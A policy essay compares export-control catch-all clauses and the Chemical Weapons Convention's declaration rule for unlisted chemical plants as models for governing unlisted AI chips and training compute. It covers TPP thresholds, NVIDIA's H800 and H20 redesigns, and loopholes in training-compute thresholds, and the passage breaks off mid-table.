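# End-use catch-all export controls as a model for covering unlisted AI compute

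## Control lists, licences and catch-all clauses

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge out of a country without the government's permission, called an export licence. Governments publish control lists, which use technical parameters to define the goods, software and technology that need a licence. Many governments also have a catch-all, a rule that brings unlisted items or facilities under control if they meet some other test. In export law, the test is usually what the buyer intends to do with the goods, or who the buyer is.

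Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, mainly through its control list. But a manufacturer can design a chip that falls just below the list's thresholds, and a customer who cannot get the better chip can buy more of the weaker one or rent time on chips in another country. Governments faced a similar problem decades earlier, when ordinary industrial goods ended up in weapons programmes, and they responded with catch-all clauses. Whether these clauses would also work for computing power depends on how they operate, which is easiest to explain by starting with the usual case of a listed good and a licence.

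### What a licence does

According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the US Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning commercial goods that also have military or similar uses. AI chips fall under Commerce. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the American control list.

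Nilsson (2000), a US Commerce Department official, explains in *"Catch All" Controls* that Commerce refers licence applications to other departments, most often Defense, Energy and State. Together they consider whether the item suits its stated use, what it could add to a weapons programme, how likely it is to be diverted, and what record the buyer and the importing country have. Licences also vary in scope. The European Union's first regulation on dual-use goods, *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (Council of the European Union, 1994), provided for individual licences, "global" licences that let one exporter sell a type of goods to one or more named countries, and general licences covering a whole category. The authorities could require a statement of end use, restrict re-export, and revoke licences.

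A licence requirement is therefore less restrictive than a ban. Officials review the sale before the goods are shipped, and they may well approve it.

### How a list describes a chip

The entry for AI chips on the American list has the number 3A090. BIS created it in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the rewritten text. Its main test is a single number, total processing performance (TPP), with a threshold of 4,800 in that version. The definition is:

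TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count each one as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, and including it puts arithmetic at different speeds and precisions on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it contains several processing units, the exporter adds their results together.

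Take NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip save work when many of the numbers are zero, and which, according to NVIDIA, doubles standard performance. BIS counts only dense processing, without that saving, so the relevant rate is half as high, about 989 trillion. Lockwood, in reference notes on the chip, lists the same dense figure. The data-sheet rate already contains the factor of 2, which leaves:

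TPP of an H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100's processing speed multiplied by bit length is more than three times the threshold. The result is the same at 8 bits as at 16, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, applied the US export-control criteria of 2022 and 2025 to NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. No chip released before 2019 met either set of criteria, while most released from 2020 onwards met at least one, so the criteria roughly separated older generations of hardware from newer ones.

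The think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) criticises TPP even as a measure of a single chip, because it treats operations at different bit lengths as comparable when for much AI work they are not. NVIDIA's GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8. The formula multiplies each speed by its bit length and takes the higher product, which is 60,000 at 4 bits. At 8 bits the figure would be 40,000, and IFP found no leading developer yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training. An exporter can easily calculate either number, but it is harder to decide which one reflects a capability that should concern a government.

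Officials have replaced such a measure before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records the replacement of CTP, an earlier measure of computer performance, which an interagency group judged "unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology". Among other faults, CTP treated cheap off-the-shelf machines the same as specialised supercomputers. TPP was still in use in August 2026, when CustomsMobile's copy of the EAR included a requirement that licence applicants state the total TPP of each AI item.

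### Goods just outside an entry

Under the 2023 text, a chip that meets none of the criteria in 3A090 is normally still controlled under a lower entry, 3A991.p, which covers integrated circuits not specified elsewhere that can perform 8 trillion operations a second or more. BIS controls that entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, and an ordinary sale to China needs no licence on that ground. According to Nilsson, over 95 per cent of American exports appear nowhere on the list.

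An item is "unlisted" here if no entry that imposes the relevant licence requirement covers it, even if a weaker entry does. A chip just below the 3A090 thresholds is unlisted in this sense. It can still need a licence because, as Cremean notes, American goods missing from the list remain subject to controls on their end use and end user.

### Training compute

TPP describes a chip's processing rate, but much of the concern behind the chip rules is about what people build with chips. The common measure for that is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. To calculate training compute from TPP, one has to know how many chips the developer ran, for how long, and what share of their theoretical speed the training achieved.

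A developer that runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations (10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). Fifty thousand chips with a fifth of the speed would reach the same total in the same time, if the developer could connect and power them as efficiently. With only 10,000 of the slower chips, it would take 450 days. Larger clusters of slower chips cost more to build and run, but the extra cost can be modest. IFP estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s, which are closely related to the H100, to build training clusters as powerful as those of American laboratories with newer chips for about 50 per cent more money.

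For export law, the important difference between TPP and training compute is that a seller can read a chip's TPP off the data sheet before shipping it, whereas training compute depends on what the buyer does afterwards, possibly with chips from several sellers. A rule aimed at frontier training, meaning training (including reinforcement learning) that produces models at or near the most capable level of the time, therefore has to address the buyer's intentions or facilities, which a control list alone does not do.

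### Where catch-all clauses came from

The American catch-all predates the war that made it prominent. According to Nilsson, US officials realised in the 1970s that their export controls, though among the broadest in the world, did not stop foreign weapons programmes from using common goods. The United States responded in the early 1980s with a catch-all for nuclear end uses.

The wider version was a response to Iraq's weapons programmes. Before and during the 1991 Gulf War, American officials found that Iraq had used what Nilsson calls "low-level dual-use items" to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The United States was also relaxing its export controls as the Cold War ended, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. A clause based on how goods would be used, whatever their capability, offered a way to free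 most trade and still block sales to a chemical weapons plant.

The administration of George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990 (Bush 1991, report to Congress, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The press secretary's statement, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, promised controls on 50 chemicals, licences for exports that might be related to missiles or to chemical or biological weapons, and penalties for Americans who knowingly helped such programmes. The Wisconsin Project's contemporary account, *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, adds that the plan required licences for any goods going to publicly listed entities "engaged in activities of proliferation concern". On 7 March 1991 the White House (1991) announced the regulations, which applied to exporters who "know or are informed" that they would be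 assisting a weapons programme. They appeared in the *Federal Register* six days later.

In the statement that introduced the initiative, the president also approved several of the supercomputer exports then pending for Brazil, India and China, subject to safeguards meant to keep the machines in peaceful civilian use.

*Licensing Mass Destruction*, the Wisconsin Project's analysis of Commerce Department records, found that the department had licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. Iraq therefore did not arm itself mainly through gaps in the list. A catch-all sends more applications to the same officials, which helps only if they are prepared to refuse.

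The European Union included its own catch-all clause in its dual-use regulation of 19 December 1994, which applied from 1 July 1995. The clause required a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities had told the exporter that the goods might be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles to carry them. An exporter who was already aware of such a purpose had to notify the authorities, who then decided whether to require a licence.

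Stewart, writing on the history of international nuclear trade controls, argues that the reforms prompted by Iraq were improvements but too narrow. Governments prioritised extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and on trade they settled for ad hoc and voluntary measures instead of universal, treaty-based ones. Chemicals are covered by a treaty, which contains a catch-all that works quite differently.

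### Licence or declaration

An end-use clause requires a licence because of what the item will be used for, and an end-user clause because of who will receive or use it. Under the American and European rules, either clause applies only when the exporter has the necessary knowledge or the government has told the exporter that a licence is required. Otherwise, the exporter may ship an unlisted item without a licence, in any quantity.

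The Chemical Weapons Convention has a declaration-based catch-all that requires plants making unlisted chemicals above a certain quantity to be declared. More generally, a rule of this kind requires operators to report every facility above a size limit and allows inspectors to visit, whether or not anyone knows of or suspects misuse.

| | Declaration-based catch-all | End-use or end-user clause |
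|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The facility exceeds a size limit | The exporter knows of a forbidden use or user, or has notice from the government |
| Who must act | The operator, by reporting the facility | The exporter, by seeking a licence or alerting the authorities |
| What the state learns | Where the large facilities are and what they do in outline | Details of particular sales that looked suspect to the exporter or to officials |
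| Who is covered | Every operator above the limit, however innocent | Exporters with knowledge or notice, however small the sale |

Declaration rules and end-use clauses differ most in what a government can infer when nobody has filed anything. An operator who has not declared a large plant has broken the rule, and anyone who finds the plant can prove it. If no exporter has applied for a licence under an end-use clause, there may have been no sales covered by the clause, or the sellers may not have known about the end use, or they may have known and kept quiet, and the government cannot tell which from the paperwork. However, a licence requirement lets officials block a sale before the buyer has the goods, which a declaration alone does not.

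An end-use clause is attractive for AI because it needs no performance threshold, so designing a chip to fall just below one would not take it outside the clause. One question is whether such a clause, as governments have written it or might rewrite it, could cover frontier training on unlisted chips, and on chips that the developer rents over a network instead of buying. The other is reliability, meaning how often sellers and officials have had the knowledge these clauses depend on, and what they did when they had it.

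## How fixed thresholds miss chips and training runs

Export controls set thresholds for the performance of a single chip, and AI regulation sets them for the total computation used to train a model. A developer can get around a chip threshold by buying more chips, and around a training threshold by reaching the same capability with less computation that counts toward it. Officials can close some of these gaps by revising a number or wording, but others would remain whatever number they chose.

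### The limits in the chip entry

The American entry for AI chips, 3A090, combines TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. (The area includes only silicon with the non-planar transistors of recent manufacturing processes.) Under the text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a data-centre chip is listed if it fits any row of this table:

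| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density limits catch small chips that are fast for their size. Without them, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into several weaker chips for the buyer to combine.

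The entry also has a marketing test, which leaves out any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,000 is unlisted, while a data-centre chip with the same TPP and a density of 2 needs a licence for China. This spares a large consumer trade, but buyers can use the cards for purposes other than games. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates sales of AI chips, notes that some AI practitioners work with gaming chips.

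The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect in November 2026. Its summary lists changes to destinations, remote access and the checks on chip factories, but none to these limits.

### Chips designed to fit underneath

NVIDIA has redesigned its chips for China to fall outside successive versions of the entry. The October 2022 version covered only chips that combined high processing performance with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA kept the AI processing speed of its A100 and H100, slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Epoch AI estimates that the two chips brought in about 20 per cent of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue until October 2023, when BIS dropped the connection test. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, about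 15,800, which was far above the new limit.

NVIDIA began shipping a replacement, the H20, in February 2024. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to the specification quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b.1. The H20 also falls outside paragraph b.2, because its density is about 2.9 and the limit is 3.2. Its density is low because NVIDIA makes it from the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but cuts most of its speed. The density limits were meant for small, fast chips, so a large chip running far below its potential can stay under them. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes both the H800 and the H20 as chips with reduced performance "in order to slide under"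 the thresholds.

TPP does not measure memory either. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's. This helps most when the chip is running a trained model, because it then spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters.

### Quantity

The H20's specifications allow an estimate of what it costs to make up for slow chips with more of them. Suppose that a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations, the largest figure in the American rules on training, in 120 days (10.37 million seconds), and that its H20s run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate:

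Operations per chip = 148 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 10.37 million ≈ 6.14 × 10²⁰

Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (6.14 × 10²⁰) ≈ 163,000

The same run would take about 24,400 H100s. At Epoch AI's average prices for 2024, the H20s would cost about $2.0 billion and the H100s about $0.7 billion, before networking, buildings and electricity. The limit therefore roughly triples the developer's chip costs. The increase may be larger in practice, because keeping 163,000 chips busy on one job is hard and they may not reach the assumed 40 per cent utilisation.

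NVIDIA sold enough H20s for several such clusters. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report in which analysts estimated that about 1 million were shipped in 2024. NVIDIA sold another $4.6 billion worth in spring 2025, or about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price of about $11,400. The total of about 1.4 million is over eight times the number in the example, although several companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, were competing for NVIDIA's chips.

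In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales to China by sending NVIDIA a letter, without changing the list, but it later relented. Windows Central, citing Reuters, reported that NVIDIA then had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had ordered 300,000 more. It is unclear how many of those reached China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) later wrote that officials had approved H20 exports only in limited quantities.

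A per-chip limit does not cap the size of a cluster. BIS could lower the threshold, but halving the permitted TPP would only double the number of chips a developer needs, and would bring more ordinary products onto the list.

### Licences for chips above the limit

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell listed data-centre chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The presumption of denial remains for faster chips, for re-exports from other countries, and for Chinese-owned companies operating outside China.

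To get the more favourable review, an exporter must certify that American customers will not face delays and that the chips are not for military or weapons use. It must also describe how the buyer will screen remote users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export.

The rule also limits the combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau to half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. BIS can impose this limit because the chips already need a licence, but it cannot impose it on an unlisted chip. The limit rises with American sales, so it has no fixed relation to what a Chinese buyer could train.

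*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (IFP, 2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips*, reports that records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". An H200 is as fast as an H100 at this kind of arithmetic, so the 10²⁶ run above would take about 24,400 H200s, under 3 per cent of the number approved. The threshold worked as intended here, since sellers had to apply for licences and officials chose to approve them.

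### Thresholds for training runs

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because nothing else in the provision gives regulators a clear cut-off. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when Ansari reviewed the rules in April 2026 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

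The American figure is 10²⁶, and neither of the federal rules that used it survives:

- Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- In the same month the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the entry in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

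California's legislature also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a cost threshold of $100 million, in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. A narrower California law, signed in September 2025, uses the same compute threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it.

### How capable models stay below a training threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that raise a model's capability without adding much to the compute counted toward legal thresholds. They caution that their estimates of the compute saved come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

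A developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tune it heavily, which means training it further on a smaller, specially chosen set of data. The EU text refers to "cumulative" computation, but Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found a measurable performance gain of about 2 per cent once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original computation, and they proposed counting fine-tuning from 15 per cent.

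In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can reduce the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might perform as well as one trained without distillation using 10²⁶. A regulator could add the computation used to train the stronger model to the new model's total, or multiply the new model's figure by ten. But if the stronger model belongs to another company, the developer may not know how much computation went into it.

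Model expansion, which means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it, saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the operations needed to train from scratch. A model that would otherwise need 2 × 10²⁵ operations might then need between about 0.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵, and only the lower part of that range falls below the EU threshold.

Training thresholds do not count inference-time compute, which is the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it. Models that reason at length before answering use a great deal of it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can generally replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they say 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. This makes each answer far more expensive,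 so it is a poor way to serve millions of customers, but the expense would matter less to someone who wanted a few very good answers to a dangerous question.

A well-known case from early 2025 shows how far below the thresholds a strong model could already be. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek built it on its earlier model V3, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time and which the company trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The usual approximation is six operations per active parameter per token:

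6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that DeepSeek trained the two models largely on NVIDIA chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s, so the models escaped the chip limits as well. This is one company's result from nearly two years ago, and the leading models of the time generally took more computation. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and knew of none above 10²⁶.

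Splitting a run across several sites makes its total computation harder for anyone but the developer to check, though it does not reduce the total under a law that counts cumulative computation. Ansari notes that the EU, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that a customer refused by one cloud provider can divide the work among others. Even a single site could have escaped notice under Executive Order 14110, which also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The 163,000 H20s in the example have a combined peak of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ at 16 bits, about a quarter of the limit. A cluster at the limit, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would finish a 10²⁶ run in about a month, so a developer willing to take longer could use a cluster below the limit.

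### What an update can repair

There is still a good case for thresholds. Ansari argues for regulating compute because large training runs need conspicuous, power-hungry facilities, governments can withhold the chips, and operations can be counted. Caputo adds that thresholds based on scale let regulators concentrate on a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone. A developer can estimate its training compute before a run begins, and an exporter can calculate whether a chip exceeds a threshold from its data sheet alone. An imprecise number may be good enough for choosing which models deserve a closer look.

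Even numerical rules can be hard to follow. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on its 2022 chip controls, one respondent complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation in 3A090. A rule that depends on what the exporter knows about a customer would require even more judgement.

Officials can close several of these gaps by revising the thresholds. BIS ended sales of the H800 by dropping its test for connection speed between chips. Legislators can count fine-tuning, as California now does, and can add the computation used for an expanded model to that used for the original. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses split sites by counting linked data centres together towards a limit of 12 million TPP, although the licence requirement covers only listed chips and items containing them.

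Revisions take time, however. NVIDIA sold the A800 and H800 for about a year and the H20 for 14 months before the government restricted them, and a new rule does not recover chips already delivered. Officials also cannot give much warning of a new rule. BIS defended the abrupt start of its 2022 controls by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

It is unclear whether training thresholds should rise or fall. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. One proposal would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations for this reason. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If that requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶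 operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Raising the threshold would exempt models that have become ordinary, but it would also exempt models with abilities that worried regulators when they set the old threshold.

Raising or lowering the thresholds would not catch a developer that buys unlisted chips in bulk, trains on the outputs of a rival's model, or lets a modest model reason for a very long time.

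## Declaration without suspicion: the chemical weapons treaty's rule for unlisted chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, also works from lists. Its three schedules name toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, called precursors. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Member states must declare facilities that work with these chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them.

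A factory that makes only unlisted pesticides may have reactors that could also make a nerve agent, much as a large cluster of unlisted chips can carry out a frontier training run. The treaty therefore has a fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", for large plants whose products are not on any schedule. The UK government's guidance for companies (2016) says these plants matter because of their "versatile production capabilities".

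### Which plants a state must declare

The category depends on the term "discrete organic chemical", which the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines as any compound of carbon except carbon's oxides and sulphides and the metal carbonates. The compound must also be identifiable by its chemical name, by its structural formula if known, and by its Chemical Abstracts registry number if it has one. Most solvents, dyes, medicines and pesticides qualify, but carbon dioxide and limestone do not.

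Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, requires each state to list every plant site that passed either of two limits in the previous calendar year:

- The site produced more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in total.
- At least one plant on the site produced more than 30 tonnes of a single unscheduled discrete organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

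The lower limit covers the chemistry closest to known weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. But the 30-tonne limit applies to each chemical separately. A site that makes 25 tonnes each of three phosphorus compounds does not have to be declared, because each compound is under 30 tonnes and the 75-tonne total is below the higher limit.

Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, which excludes many oil refineries. Both limits also count only chemicals "produced by synthesis", and it is debatable whether that includes chemicals that living cells make in a fermentation tank. Member states were still consulting on such processes in 2024, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025).

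A company making aspirin ingredients has the same declaration duty as one secretly planning to make weapons, and an official can use production records to check whether it applies.

### What the declaration contains

The treaty requires governments to make the declarations, using information they collect from companies under national law. For each site, the government gives the names of the site and its owner or operator, the precise location, the main activities, and the approximate number of plants making the chemicals in question. It reports production only in broad ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. For chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, it reports a range for each plant, and the lowest range is under 200 tonnes.

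The form does not require chemical names, customers or recipes, so a competitor or an inspector looking for a weapons programme would learn little from it. Governments must update the list within 90 days of the start of each year, and OPCW staff pass it to any other member state that asks.

### How inspections work

Only some declared sites are open to routine inspection. A site declared only for its phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemicals qualifies if one of its plants makes more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical in a year. A plant making 100 tonnes is therefore declared, but inspectors cannot routinely visit it.

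OPCW staff select sites for inspection at random by computer, with weights for geographical spread and for what they know about each site. The treaty also provides for a third weight, based on proposals from member states, but leaves those states to agree on how it would work. No site may receive more than two of these inspections in a year.

Each country also has an annual cap, which covers these sites and Schedule 3 sites together:

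Maximum inspections = 3 + 5% of the country's declared sites in the two categories, or 20 if that is lower

A country with 20 sites can receive at most four inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of them. The cap rises to 20 inspections at 340 sites and goes no higher, so a country with 1,000 sites can have at most 2 per cent of them inspected in a year. The countries with the largest chemical industries therefore have the lowest maximum inspection rates. According to the UN disarmament office UNODA, China received its 500th industry inspection of any kind in 2024, 27 years after the treaty took effect.

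The host government gets at least 120 hours' notice before inspectors reach the site. They may stay for up to 24 hours, or longer if both sides agree. They focus on the plants that make the declared chemicals, and the government can manage their access to protect sensitive information. Inspectors see records only where both sides agree that this would help. They may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but they need the government's consent to send a sample to an outside laboratory.

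During the visit, inspectors check that the site's activities match its declaration, and in particular that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. The rule covers a plant without reference to any list of weapons, but inspectors use such a list to decide what to look for, so they can miss a new weapon. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned five people in England in 2018, were added to Schedule 1 only in 2020, so before then a check for Schedule 1 chemicals did not cover them.

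### What inspectors have found

The OPCW's report gives these figures for 2024. The last two columns are calculated from its totals:

| Type of facility | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected | Share inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

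The catch-all category contains 84 per cent of all declarable facilities, and eighty countries have at least one facility in it. At the 2024 rate, an average site would be inspected once every 32 years. If all sites had the same chance of selection, a plant that made something illegal for five years would have about a 14 per cent chance of being inspected at least once in that time. The owner would have five days to prepare for an inspection.

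In the 200 industry inspections that year, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's more serious type of finding. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Because of mistakes in declarations, three visits went to "other" facilities that did not qualify for inspection. Only six inspections involved sampling and analysis.

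These results are good evidence that the declaration paperwork works, with a steady rate of honest error. They are much weaker evidence that no declared plant has been misused, because inspectors visited few plants and rarely took samples. They provide no evidence about plants that governments have hidden.

Syria shows how long a government can mislead inspectors who are investigating it closely. It joined the treaty in 2013 and had to declare its weapons programme, which requires far more detail than listing ordinary factories. By the end of 2024 it had amended that declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and work on six chemical warfare agents. Of the 26 problems OPCW staff had raised, 19 were still unresolved.

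The treaty does have a procedure for suspicious sites. Any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another. The target cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that no state has ever requested one. By August 2025 the organisation had carried out 4,891 routine industry inspections. Much of the difference is probably because demanding a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, while a routine inspection implies no wrongdoing. Governments have also had other ways to investigate, including the special missions to Syria.

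### The argument over numbers

Member states have long disagreed about whether plants making unlisted chemicals deserve this attention. Horner's *CWC Members Debate Inspection Distribution* describes a dispute over the 2011 budget. The OPCW had funded 125 inspections of these plants in 2010, and Western countries wanted 128 for 2011. China, India and others objected. After what an American official called "some pretty intense discussion", the members settled on 127 and gave up one Schedule 3 inspection in exchange.

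Each visit cost about $10,000 and the OPCW's budget was around $100 million, so money was hardly the issue. China and the Non-Aligned Movement argued for a "hierarchy of risk", under which inspectors would spend more of their time at facilities handling scheduled chemicals. Those chemicals have a known connection with weapons, and most of the 5,000 or so other sites do not. The opposing argument is that a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to choose the sites that inspectors visit most, and that a flexible plant can switch products. Countries also disagreed about who would bear the burden of inspections. China and India had more than 2,000 of the other sites between them, although under the cap they could together receive at most 40 inspections a year for these and Schedule 3 sites combined.

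By 2024 the number of Schedule 3 inspections had fallen from 29 to 10, and inspectors were visiting the two groups at nearly the same rate, so practice no longer follows the hierarchy, at least for those two groups.

More recent arguments have been about the total number of inspections across all categories. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. The OPCW's budget decision (2025) provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, with the money for 2027 subject to a review in 2026. In its statement on that budget, *Agenda Item 13* (2025), India urged the OPCW to keep to 241 and suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short. Britain was still calling for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). India's support for a higher total does not necessarily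 mean it wants more visits to plants making unlisted chemicals.

### The ban that depends on purpose

The treaty's prohibition is in Articles I and II, not in the declaration rule. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The schedules only determine which chemicals governments must report and inspectors must monitor, and do not limit the ban.

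The two rules treat chlorine very differently. It is on no schedule, and because it contains no carbon, a plant that makes only chlorine falls outside Part IX, however large it is. Water companies use chlorine every day, but anyone who fills a cylinder with it to drop on a town has made a chemical weapon. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine cylinders on Saraqib and Douma in 2018.

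The criterion resembles an end-use clause, but it applies to whoever holds or makes the chemical, not to a seller who must learn someone else's plans. The treaty also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose, a test that does not depend on knowing anyone's intentions. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks needs grams of nerve agent, so a store of several tonnes would undermine its explanation.

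The treaty combines a ban based on intent with a declaration requirement that applies regardless of intent. The ban has no minimum quantity and no list to keep up to date, but enforcing it requires evidence of purpose. Declarations show governments where large-scale production is possible. Governments can compare them with intelligence, trade figures or satellite images to find large plants that nobody has declared.

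### A data centre declared in the same way

A government that applied this method to computing might require operators to declare any site, whatever chips it contains, where the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12 million or the computing equipment can draw more than 10 megawatts. The first figure comes from BIS's November 2026 rule on linked data centres, and the second is only an illustration.

The 120-day run of 10²⁶ operations in the previous section needed about 163,000 H20s or 24,400 H100s. NVIDIA rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700 watts, so the two sites compare as follows, before counting networking and cooling:

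| | H20 site | H100 site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 163,000 | 24,400 |
| TPP of each chip | 2,368 | 15,800 |
| Combined TPP | about 386 million | about 386 million |
| Power for the chips | about 65 megawatts | about 17 megawatts |

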